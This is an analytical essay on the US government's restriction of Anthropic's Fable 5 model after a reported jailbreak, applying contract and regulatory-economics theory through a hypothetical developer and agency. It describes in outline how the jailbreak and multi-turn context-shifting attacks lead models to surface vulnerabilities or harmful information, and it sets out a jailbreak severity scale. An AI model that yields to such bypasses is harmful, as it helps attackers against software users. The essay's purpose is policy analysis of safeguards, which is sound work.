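- The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. This is the company's own figure and covers only that technique, so it gives no indication of how Fable 5 would fare against a different one.
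- The classifier also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.
- The company made four commitments to the government, which combine existing work with new proposals.

The commitments are these:

1. Before the broad release of models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic will give government partners early access to the models and their safeguards, along with technical staff to help with testing.
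2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
3. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

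Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks and began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, says the US lifted the controls in exchange for a shorter list of promises, including one to report malicious activity. All four published commitments are Anthropic's, and none specifies a test result that would let a model stay on the market.

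### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic mainly argues that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It says that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also says that all eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If this is right, removing Fable 5 from the market took little away from attackers.

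This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, but a technique that gets a strong model to find easy flaws might also get it to find hard ones that weaker models would miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, and it may well be right, but outsiders have mostly had to take its word. Officials told FOX Business the opposite, that the technique opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had checked Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". At the July hearing, Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. None of these statements came with technical details that an outsider could check.

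Sacks also argued, more generally, that Anthropic itself had called for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a bypass that let people operate it could hardly be minor. This argument has some force against a company that had described the danger in such terms, but it works only if the bypass really gave access to Mythos's capabilities, which was in dispute.

When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. But Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's opinion, and CAISI may have formed it only after the directive.

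Most of the outside experts who spoke up opposed the restriction. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* dates the letter to 14 June, the Sunday after the directive. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories feared developers would remove abilities that defenders need to find and repair vulnerabilities. Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said Amazon's findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models.

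Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and said that the prompts were the kind defenders ordinarily use and that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. Her opinion is the most informative from outside, but it is not fully independent, because Anthropic gave her the report and brought her in to assess it. An administration official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she was right.

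Other critics objected to the process, and their criticisms would hold even if the bypass was dangerous. Johnson reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

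### Did either side break an agreed term?

Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. But the agencies had not yet finished the order's voluntary framework, so on 9 June there was no procedure that Anthropic could have promised to follow and then violated. The company had also given the government access before release, as the order asks.

Officials may have set further terms in private. The official who spoke to FOX Business mentioned "expectations" from before the rollout. If those included taking the model down whenever the government reported a jailbreak, Anthropic broke an agreed term on 12 June. No one has publicly described such a term.

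The public record does not show that either side broke an agreement, though it does suggest that they left the same talks with different expectations. Anthropic claimed that the government explicitly approved the release, but permission to release a model is not a promise not to restrict it later. The source who spoke to Axios claimed only that the government had not objected, and Anthropic's own posts of 12 and 30 June mention joint testing before launch but no approval.

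### Did the government apply an unstated standard?

This would require that officials judged Fable 5 by a requirement Anthropic could not have known when it released the model, and there is fair evidence that they did. The letter gave no reasons. An official told Axios only after the shutdown that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, so that the government could first make sure its defences were ready. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports a request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which fits such a rule. However, OpenAI learned of that limit before a general release, while Anthropic learned of the restriction on Fable 5 three days after the model's general release.

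The standard the government applied is less clear. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those, and Fable 5 would still have failed such a test when it returned on 1 July with a fix for one technique. The government may have dropped that demand, or its real requirement may have been that a company act at once when officials raise an alarm. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A duty to pause on request could be a sensible deployment condition, but a developer needs to know before release that the duty exists, who may invoke it, and on what evidence.

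### Did new evidence justify a new condition?

Amazon's report provided new information after the release, but that justifies tightening the terms only if it would have changed the original ones. Anthropic had already said that people would find narrow jailbreaks, so finding one was not in itself surprising. If the parties had known about this one on 8 June, they might well have agreed on the classifier that Anthropic trained later. That would support demanding a repair within a few weeks. To justify cutting off hundreds of millions of users (Anthropic's figure) in the meantime, the government would need evidence that the bypass gave attackers substantial new help, which it may have but has not shown.

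The report also cannot explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards by design, and Anthropic was relying on a restricted list of users to keep it safe. A concern about who had access would explain it better. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports such a concern, and Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks of a product reaching people who are not supposed to have it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about the jailbreak. If Chinese access was nonetheless a reason for the directive, Anthropic's arguments on Friday afternoon did not address it.

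On the public evidence, the government most plausibly applied a standard it had not stated, prompted by a real but apparently modest discovery. Classified findings could change this judgement.

The case that the tightening was opportunistic is weaker. Some officials had wanted export controls before the launch, and a shutdown after the release did far more harm to Anthropic. But the government could have sent the same letter on 8 June, and there is no sign that it waited until Anthropic had more to lose. Its officials seem to have acted out of alarm and in a hurry, though this did not reduce the harm to Anthropic, which already had a product on the market.

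## Why can no agreement on model safety cover every case, and who decides in the gaps?

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, no public document settled what should happen if someone found a narrow way around its safeguards. Economists have studied such gaps since the 1980s as "incomplete contracts". They argue that careful drafting shrinks the gaps but does not close them, so it matters a great deal who may decide when something happens that the agreement doesn't cover.

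### Where the gaps come from

Tirole's survey *Incomplete Contracts: Where Do We Stand?* (1999) gives three reasons why a contract may fail to cover an event, all of which apply to agreements on AI models. The parties may not have foreseen the event, may have found it too costly to describe, or may have known that no court could verify it.

Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, but it could hardly have listed the one that Amazon's researchers found. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code", which honest customers routinely ask for. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.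 People can phrase the same request in endless ways, while the number of rules that block it is limited. The proof implies that no developer can meet a demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass, though it does not show that the remaining bypasses are dangerous. A sensible agreement therefore needs a term covering what happens when somebody bypasses the safeguards.

Other events are easy to foresee but take a lot of work to describe. Halden and the agency both know that criminals might use Heron, and they might like to agree that the threshold rises if Heron adds more than $50 million a year to the damage from cybercrime. To apply that term, they would have to convert test results into damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) attempts this with nine risk models and panels of human experts and language models as estimators, but its estimates still have "significant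 uncertainty". The description would also become outdated quickly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a capability that counts as advanced today may become ordinary defensive practice.

Sometimes both parties know what happened but cannot prove it to a court. Hart and Moore (1988) model this problem in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*. A buyer and a seller sign a contract, invest in preparing for the trade, and only then learn what it is worth to the buyer and what it costs the seller. A court can see what they paid each other and whether they traded, but it cannot tell who was to blame if they did not. The contract can therefore set only two prices, p₁ if they trade and p₀ if they do not. Both will want to trade only if p₁ − p₀ is at least the seller's cost and at most the buyer's value. Otherwise one of them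 holds out until they renegotiate.

A judge reviewing the events of 12 June would face much the same problem. The judge could establish that Fable 5 went offline that evening, but would find it harder to tell whether Anthropic had refused a reasonable repair or the government had left no time for one.

### Residual control rights

Somebody has to decide what the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights that a contract spells out from the residual rights of control, which cover everything else. They define ownership as holding these residual rights. For example, a company that rents out a van can use the contract to forbid trips abroad. If the contract doesn't mention repainting, the company still decides whether the van can be repainted, because it owns the van.

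Suppose that a researcher finds a flaw in Heron's classifier that the agreement does not cover. A repair would spare the public $12 million in damage but cost Halden $20 million in lost sales, so it is not worth making. If Halden has the right to decide, it does nothing and pays nothing. If the agency has that right and considers only the damage to the public, Halden must pay it to leave the classifier alone. The agency wants at least $12 million, Halden would pay up to $20 million, and if they split the difference, as Grossman and Hart assume, Halden pays $16 million. Nobody makes the repair in either case, but Halden is $16 million worse off when the agency decides, and a company that expects to lose such sums will act differently long before any flaw appears.

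Grossman and Hart conclude that control should go to the party whose effort matters most and is hardest to write into a contract. Their main example is American insurance, where some agents own their client lists and others sell for a company that owns the list. Agents tend to own the list in lines of insurance where keeping a client depends heavily on the agent's continuing effort.

Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the theory to many people and many assets, and described ownership as the power to exclude others from using an asset. In their model, assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner, a rule that applies to Heron and its classifier. They also found that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset, because two parties with vetoes can block each other, so each has to share the benefit of its own investment.

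### Who holds control over a released model?

Threshold agreements come close to having two vetoes. The state holds one through powers outside the agreement, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. These powers are strong but crude, since officials can force a model off the market in an afternoon but cannot adjust its classifier. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, accepts that national security requires discretion, but she finds "the absence of any meaningful process" striking, in an essay quoted by Gold (2026) in *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*. In the theory's terms, she would let the state keep its residual right but limit how it uses that right.

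The developer's control is less visible and operates every day. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and says it may add items to the prohibited category or remove them. It can also widen or narrow the "safety margin" of probably harmless requests it blocks. Halden has the same freedom with Heron as long as its classifier still blocks 950 of the agency's 1,000 requests.

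A developer also decides much of what officials learn. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, but the company will usually be the first to judge which are significant. Legislation can strengthen this control. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that new laws increasingly build companies' own safety frameworks into reporting requirements.

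The release of Fable 5 shows what can happen when nobody has said who decides by default. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, officials appeared to blame Anthropic for not waiting for a clearinghouse that did not exist yet. The clearinghouse was planned under the executive order and could have signed off on the release. Each side assumed the decision was its own. A sentence in the order stating who decides on releases before the clearinghouse opens might have prevented this dispute.

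### How a regulator differs from a trading partner

Grossman, Hart and Moore wrote about firms that trade with each other, and some of their reasoning doesn't apply to a government agency. After a surprise, firms can pay each other to reach a sensible outcome, but Halden cannot lawfully pay the agency $16 million to leave its classifier alone. It might offer something in kind, such as computing power for government tests, which Anthropic included in its June commitments, but officials cannot openly sell a decision about public safety. Without a bargain, the agency in the example would order a $20 million repair to prevent $12 million of damage. Giving control to the wrong party can therefore produce bad decisions when one party is an agency, whereas between firms that bargain freely it mainly changes who pays and how much each invests.

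The agency also owns no asset in the usual sense. Its power to keep Heron off the market comes from public law, so the two parties cannot transfer it by contract the way one firm can sell a machine to another. Legislators assign the power and courts set its limits.

Above all, the agency acts for people who take no part in the negotiation. Terms that suit both Halden and the agency could still be bad for a hospital that criminals might attack with Heron's help. The rule that control should go to whoever makes the most important investment does not account for such harm. Taken alone, it would favour giving developers control of their safeguards, since they do most of the work on them.

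*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) applies the theory to public services by asking whether a state should run its own prisons or hire a company. A private contractor has a stronger incentive both to improve the service and to cut costs, including in ways that lower quality without breaking the contract. Private control works badly when such cuts can do great harm. Halden is in a similar position, because it knows best how to improve the classifier and also knows which kinds of request the agency never tests. This is a good argument for letting the state intervene in dangerous cases, but not for leaving open when and how it may do so.

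### Could an agreement refer to consequences instead of events?

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, questioned whether it matters that the parties to a contract cannot describe future events. Models of incomplete contracts assumed that the parties could at least foresee their possible gains and losses, since otherwise they could not decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole argued that such parties can write a contract about the gains and losses, then describe the event once it has happened and both can see it. The contract gives them a reason to describe it truthfully.

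In a simplified scheme for Heron, the parties know that the next bypass will be either serious or minor, but not what it will look like. A serious bypass would cost Halden $20 million in claims from victims and do much greater additional harm to the public. A minor one would cost Halden $2 million. A repair would cost $25 million, so Halden is tempted to call a serious bypass minor.

1. Halden declares the bypass serious or minor. If it says "serious", it makes the repair and the matter ends.
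2. If Halden says "minor", the agency can accept this or challenge it.
3. After a challenge, Halden pays a fine of $30 million. The agency must then offer to take over all the claims for $12 million.
4. If Halden accepts the offer, the agency keeps the fine. If Halden declines, the fine goes to charity and the agency has to give the charity another $30 million.

Halden will accept the offer only if it expects claims of more than $12 million, so its choice reveals what it knows. The agency therefore gains from challenging a false declaration and loses from challenging a true one. Halden expects this, so it tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. A court could enforce the scheme without knowing anything about the bypass, because it would only have to collect the payments.

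*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) shows how fragile this is. Suppose that each side's test is wrong one time in a hundred, and that serious and minor bypasses are equally common. The agency's test indicates a serious bypass, but Halden declares it minor. If the agency expects Halden to be truthful, it must conclude that Halden's own test indicated a minor bypass. A company with that result would decline the offer, because even if the challenge persuaded it that the odds were now even, it would expect claims of only $11 million. The agency would then lose $30 million, so it does not challenge. Halden can then safely say "minor" when its own test indicates a serious bypass. The paper proves that whenever a staged scheme achieves something that simpler ones cannot, arbitrarily small errors in information are enough to create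 an equilibrium with a bad result.

Hart and Moore (1999) had raised a different objection in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*. Such schemes fail if the parties renegotiate, and usually nothing can stop them. Once Halden has declined the offer, it and the agency would both rather keep their money than give $60 million to charity. Fines that both expect to cancel would not deter either of them.

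The AI case favours the critics of these schemes. Errors in testing a frontier model are not small, and in June the government and Anthropic disagreed completely about how serious Amazon's finding was. An agency seems unlikely to stake $30 million of public money on a challenge, and a government can change the law if it dislikes the outcome. Maskin and Tirole's argument would also require reliable odds for a rare and catastrophic attack, which nobody can give. Their idea is still useful for drafting, because an agreement doesn't have to list every technique for getting past a safeguard if it can refer to what the technique lets an attacker do.

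### The jailbreak severity framework

Anthropic and its partners took this approach after the June dispute. Anthropic complained that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. Officials apparently saw the problem too. During the talks, both sides accepted that the government lacked clear tools for assessing such incidents, according to the Ukrainian outlet Компьютерное Обозрение's *Уряд США та Anthropic розробляють єдині стандарти безпеки АІ*, which relays reporting by POLITICO. In early July 2026, Anthropic published the draft. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four criteria determine the level:

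- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It scores highest if it produces work at the level of an expert, or greatly speeds up real experts. If the attacker must sort a few good answers from many bad ones, the score is lower.
- Breadth: how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
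- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets 0.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates 4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials rates 0.

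Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a similar scale in November. It scores each of four closely matching criteria from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the scale in the meantime.

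A hypothetical finding shows how far such a scale can settle an argument. A researcher asks Heron to tidy up 20 old programs, and in 12 of them Heron points out a flaw that its classifier should have withheld. A weaker, free model finds 11 of the 12 flaws. The technique works on two types of flaw, and the user needs some skill to discard false alarms. The researcher reports the technique privately, but somebody later hints at it on a public forum. Halden and the agency each score the finding from 0 to 3 on each of the four criteria.

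| Criterion | Halden | Agency | Point in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 2 | Would the weaker model find the twelfth flaw with more attempts? |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 | Are two types of flaw in old programs one task or two? |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 1 | None |
| Discoverability | 1 | 2 | How much does the public hint give away? |

The agency's scores add up to 7 out of 12. Halden's other scores hardly matter, because both versions of the scale give the lowest rating to a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. The result depends on a single flaw out of twelve. This is real progress, because Halden and the agency began by disagreeing about whether Heron was dangerous and can now investigate by running the weaker model a few hundred more times. The scale would also have helped in June. Anthropic claimed that eight models could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and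 officials claimed that the technique opened up the full abilities of Mythos. Both claims are about capability gain, so testers could have compared them directly.

The scale still leaves much open, including the basis for comparison. It is unclear whether a model counts as "widely available" if only vetted customers can use it, or how many attempts it gets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question. The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same behaviour today rates 0 because every scanner detects it. Such a rule loosens as other tools improve, which is sensible and which both sides can expect from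 the start, but it makes Halden's obligations depend on what other companies release.

The choice of criteria is also open to dispute. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scoring method from 0DIN's jailbreak bounty programme, gives a higher score to a technique that works on many companies' models. Anthropic's draft instead counts kinds of attack, and lowers the score if weaker models can do the same work. Neither scale considers where the model is used. Resilient Cyber argues that the same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's live systems.

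Anthropic's draft also creates a residual right. The calculated score is a minimum, and the final level may be higher where "it is judged that the rubric underestimates real-world risk". The draft doesn't say who makes that judgment, but whoever does can only raise the level. If the agency has this right, it could still set a higher level after Halden wins the argument over the twelfth flaw's calculated score.

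The draft does not tie any rating to government action. Anthropic says it will immediately begin deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks, but no government has promised in return to leave a model on the market if a finding rates 0 or 1.

Resilient Cyber expects people to doubt a scale owned by the companies whose models it scores, and would prefer that an established standards group take it over. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes US legislation and oversight, would instead have federal agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. This would resolve the concern about self-interest, but it would also let the government rewrite the scale, so developers would still worry about later changes.

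### Measures that stop tracking the risk

An agreement can cover a case and still lead to the wrong decision. The agency uses the 1,000 test requests as a measurable proxy for the risk of real attacks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how developers can construct such proxies. They identify the ways a model could cause harm, derive test tasks from these, set the test conditions, and connect the results to a claim about risk. That connection may be sound when the parties sign the agreement, but it may weaken later.

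A well-documented example comes from software security, where the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the model for the new jailbreak scales, rates flaws from 0 to 10. For years the US government based its agencies' deadlines for repairing flaws mainly on these ratings. But the basic rating measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, not whether anyone is exploiting it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing repairs by severity rating alone was equivalent to choosing them at random. Its author has criticised the system for years and may be picking the harshest finding, but the government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced the ratings as the basis for its deadlines.

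AI developers already have a similar problem with their own tests. In a paper of 13 November, described in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model may answer the first question properly, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. Heron's threshold counts only blocked single requests, so it would miss this kind of failure.

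The threshold can weaken the proxy. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that strong rewards for measurable tasks draw effort away from tasks that are not measurable. Halden's engineers will work on the kind of request that the agency counts. If attackers learn to spread a request over twenty messages, the classifier's score could rise from 970 to 990 while Heron becomes more useful to criminals. Halden would have kept the agreement, but the agency would have a good reason to demand a change.

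*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that evaluators disclose the limits of their results instead of presenting scores as complete measures of risk. An agreement could similarly state which danger a threshold stands for. Either side could then cite the text to argue that the measure no longer fits that danger, and the agency could explain a stricter test without appearing to invent a new demand. The agreement would also have to name who decides whether the measure still fits, because Halden and the agency will seldom agree on that once money depends on it.

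## Does the risk of later tightening reduce investment in safeguards?

An agency needs some way to change a test that no longer measures the danger, but a developer that expects changes may spend less on safeguards beforehand. This depends largely on what triggers the changes. A developer has reason to spend less if the agency may take a share of a model's earnings no matter how good the safeguards are, but more if good safeguards make stricter terms less likely. Telephone and electricity companies have faced a similar risk for much longer than AI developers, and the evidence from them is mixed.

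### How hold-up works

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner who has already made an investment it cannot recover. Between Halden and Heron, it would happen in four steps.

1. Halden spends money on a safeguard that it can neither sell nor use for anything else.
2. The agency changes the terms for Heron. It can do so because it holds the residual control right over whatever the agreement leaves open.
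3. Halden now has a weaker bargaining position. At the start, it would have refused any terms that did not cover the cost of the safeguard. That money is now gone whatever Halden does, so it will accept any terms that are better than withdrawing Heron.
4. Halden foresees all this and spends less in the first place.

In the best-known example, Fisher Body supplied General Motors with car bodies under an exclusive contract, and demand rose unexpectedly in 1920. On the usual account, Fisher Body took advantage of this to charge more for the additional bodies, which led General Motors to buy the company in 1926. The economist Ronald Coase disputed this account in 2000, so the example is uncertain.

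### An example with numbers

Suppose Halden can choose how much to spend on Heron's safeguards. If it spends I million dollars, the launch is worth 20√I million, because Halden can offer a safer model to more customers. Each additional dollar adds less than the one before.

With fixed terms, Halden keeps the whole launch value and chooses I to maximize 20√I − I. An extra dollar adds 10/√I dollars to the launch value, so Halden invests until this equals 1, at I = 100. The launch is then worth $200 million, and the net gain is $100 million.

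Now suppose Halden expects the agency to impose conditions after release that take half the launch value, such as a rule that only vetted customers may use Heron. Halden keeps 10√I, and an extra dollar of investment brings it only 5/√I, so it stops at I = 25. The launch is worth $100 million. Halden receives $50 million of this and has spent $25 million, and the public gets $50 million in avoided damage. The joint net gain is $75 million, which is $25 million less than with fixed terms.

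The example assumes that Halden cares only about its expected profit, cannot reuse the safeguard, and gets no compensation. It also assumes that each dollar Halden loses is worth a dollar to the public. If each dollar lost is worth k dollars to the public, the joint net gain is 25 + 50k million dollars. Conditions that achieve nothing (k = 0) reduce the gain to $25 million. The gain is the same as with fixed terms at k = 1.5, and rises to $125 million at k = 2, although Halden still invests too little. If the government paid two-thirds of the cost of the safeguards in that case, total spending on them would rise to $225 million, and the joint gain would also be $225 million. The example also ignores any protection that safeguards give to people who are not customers, which would make a drop in spending from $100 million to $25 million more harmful.

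Unexpected tightening does not reduce the joint gain at first. If Halden expects fixed terms, it spends $100 million, and the agency's conditions then move $100 million from Halden to the public. The joint gain is still $100 million, so an agency that looks only at Heron will see no loss. The loss comes with Halden's next model, because by then the company expects tightening.

A small risk of later tightening also reduces the joint gain only slightly. If Halden thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of losing half the launch value, it spends $81 million on safeguards, and the expected joint gain falls only to $99 million. If it puts the chance at 50 per cent, it spends about $56 million, and the expected joint gain is about $94 million. An agency can therefore get most of the benefit of fixed terms without ruling out every change.

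The effect also depends on the form of the conditions. If they cost Halden a fixed $50 million regardless of how well Heron sells, Halden still spends $100 million on safeguards, because an extra dollar of spending earns as much as before. But if Halden expects a fixed cost of more than $100 million, it does not launch Heron.

### Evidence from utilities

Power stations and telephone networks are expensive, last for decades, and cannot move to another country. A regulator can allow high prices to attract investors, then cut prices once the plant exists. *Regulation Games* (Gilbert and Newbery) finds that a regulator concerned only with consumers' short-run interests would expropriate such capital. Investors seem to have noticed the danger. *Institutions and Regulatory Commitment in Utilities Privatization* (Spiller, 1992) observed that many countries had managed to privatise industrial enterprises,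 but fewer had privatised utilities. This fits the hold-up theory, although voters' attachment to public utilities might also explain it.

Regulators and utilities deal with each other for many years, so a regulator has some reason to be fair: if it underpays for one power station, it may not get another. Gilbert and Newbery (1994), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Regulatory Constitutions*, model this as a repeated game in which demand varies at random and the regulator is always tempted to underpay for past investment. They compare regulation that allows a certain rate of return on capital with and without a constitutional guarantee that the utility will receive an adequate return on money it invested prudently. Efficient investment can continue without the guarantee, but the guarantee sustains it under a wider range of conditions. This result is theoretical and does not measure how much real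 utilities invested.

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations Of Regulatory Commitment*, compared case studies of telecommunications regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to see how political institutions affect the chance that officials will expropriate or manipulate a private company. They concluded that long-term investment will not happen without a credible commitment. They also concluded that many different regulatory procedures can work, as long as something restrains arbitrary action by officials, and that a country can develop credibility even in unpromising conditions. The study supports the hold-up theory, but the five countries differ in many ways besides their regulators, so the case studies cannot isolate the effect of commitment.

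Levy and Spiller found that commitment may require inflexible rules, and that public ownership is sometimes the only feasible alternative. Jamaica chose inflexible rules for its telephone sector. In *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, Spiller and Sampson describe a system that left officials little discretion and kept adjusting prices to meet what many saw as a high required rate of return. Critics said it encouraged a tight monopoly. Spiller and Sampson defend it as a "second-best" response to the country's institutions, and report that the sector had become more dynamic and provided much better service. An agency could copy this approach by fixing Heron's threshold for years, but the rigidity would do more harm because AI changes much faster than telephone networks did.

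Britain is harder for the theory to explain. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, report that investment jumped even though the country had little experience of regulating utilities, no constitutional protection against regulatory discretion, and institutions that kept changing. So investors do not need a constitutional guarantee. Levy and Spiller's broader claim still holds if something else restrained British officials, but a claim that allows so many kinds of restraint is hard to disprove.

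The clearest evidence against the theory comes from the American electricity industry. In the 1980s, state regulators issued "disallowances" that stopped some utilities from recovering large costs from their customers. In *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, Lyon and Mayo (2005) tested whether regulators were exploiting money that the utilities had already spent. They examined investment by all the utilities under a given regulator, including those that had suffered no disallowance. These other utilities had reason to invest less if they thought an opportunistic regulator might target them next, but well-run ones had little to fear if the regulator was punishing one company for bad management. Lyon and Mayo found little evidence of opportunism and concluded that regulators mostly wanted to punish particular poorly managed utilities.

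This result shows that a regulator can impose heavy losses after an investment without frightening everyone else, as long as others can see why. It does not show that hold-up never happens. For AI, a similar test would be whether other developers cut their spending on safeguards after the government restricted Fable 5. They had some reason to think that the problem was not only Anthropic's, since Sobhan reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. But the test would need figures on each developer's spending, and a fall would be hard to detect while the whole industry is growing.

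AI developers are also less exposed than utilities in one respect. A power station must earn back its cost over decades, whereas a developer may replace a model within a year or two, so it loses less if the terms change late in a model's life. But developers who did not expect the change can also respond sooner, by investing less in safeguards for their next models.

### Which safety spending is exposed?

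The risk of later tightening discourages investment in a safeguard only if the change would make that safeguard less valuable. Halden might train its classifier on requests that closely resemble the agency's 1,000, or assign engineers to prepare Heron for the agency's testing equipment. This work loses most of its value if the agency adopts a different test. But protection against model theft, a team that watches for misuse, and general research on classifiers are useful under almost any test. Customers and other governments want them too, so Halden would pay for much of this work anyway.

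Even a generally useful safeguard can be tied to one model. Halden earns nothing from a classifier built for Heron while Heron is off the market, although it can apply what its engineers learned to the next model. Disclosure leaves Halden even more exposed to later tightening, because it cannot take back a list of weaknesses once the agency has read it.

Anthropic made several of these types of investments before it released Fable 5. In the month before launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Their experience presumably helped the company train a better classifier within three weeks of the directive, so it was still useful after the shutdown. But the other teams could not recover the time they had lost. Anthropic also set a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would block many harmless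 requests and frustrate users. The margin did not keep the model on the market, so another developer might question what it would gain from a similar one.

Hold-up is therefore more likely to reduce spending on passing a particular agency's test, and on voluntary caution, than spending on safety as a whole. Less effort to pass the test may do little harm if the test poorly reflects real attacks, but a drop in voluntary caution would matter more.

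### Could developers spend more as insurance?

A developer might respond to the risk of a shutdown by building stronger safeguards, which makes sense if they reduce that risk. In an extension of Halden's example, the company can spend $25 million, $100 million or $144 million on safeguards. The launch value is still 20√I, and the table shows Halden's expected net gain in millions of dollars. Under "tightening after a serious bypass", the agency takes half the launch value only if someone finds a serious way around the safeguards. The chance of this is 80 per cent if Halden spends $25 million, 50 per cent if it spends $100 million and 10 per cent if it spends $144 million.

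| Halden spends | Fixed terms | Tightening in every case | Tightening after a serious bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | **25** | 35 |
| 100 | **100** | 0 | 50 |
| 144 | 96 | −24 | **84** |

Halden picks the highest number in each column, shown in bold. It spends $100 million under fixed terms, $25 million if tightening comes regardless of its safeguards, and $144 million if good safeguards make tightening unlikely. The agency takes the same share of the launch value in the last two columns, but Halden spends more in the last one because better safeguards can help it avoid that loss.

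The Fable 5 restriction could lead developers to invest either more or less in safeguards. If officials will restrict a model after any bypass, more spending helps little, because no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Developers have good reason to invest in preventing serious bypasses if officials will act only on those. The government has not made clear which rule it follows, so developers may protect themselves in less useful ways, such as removing abilities that defenders need or hiding good test results.

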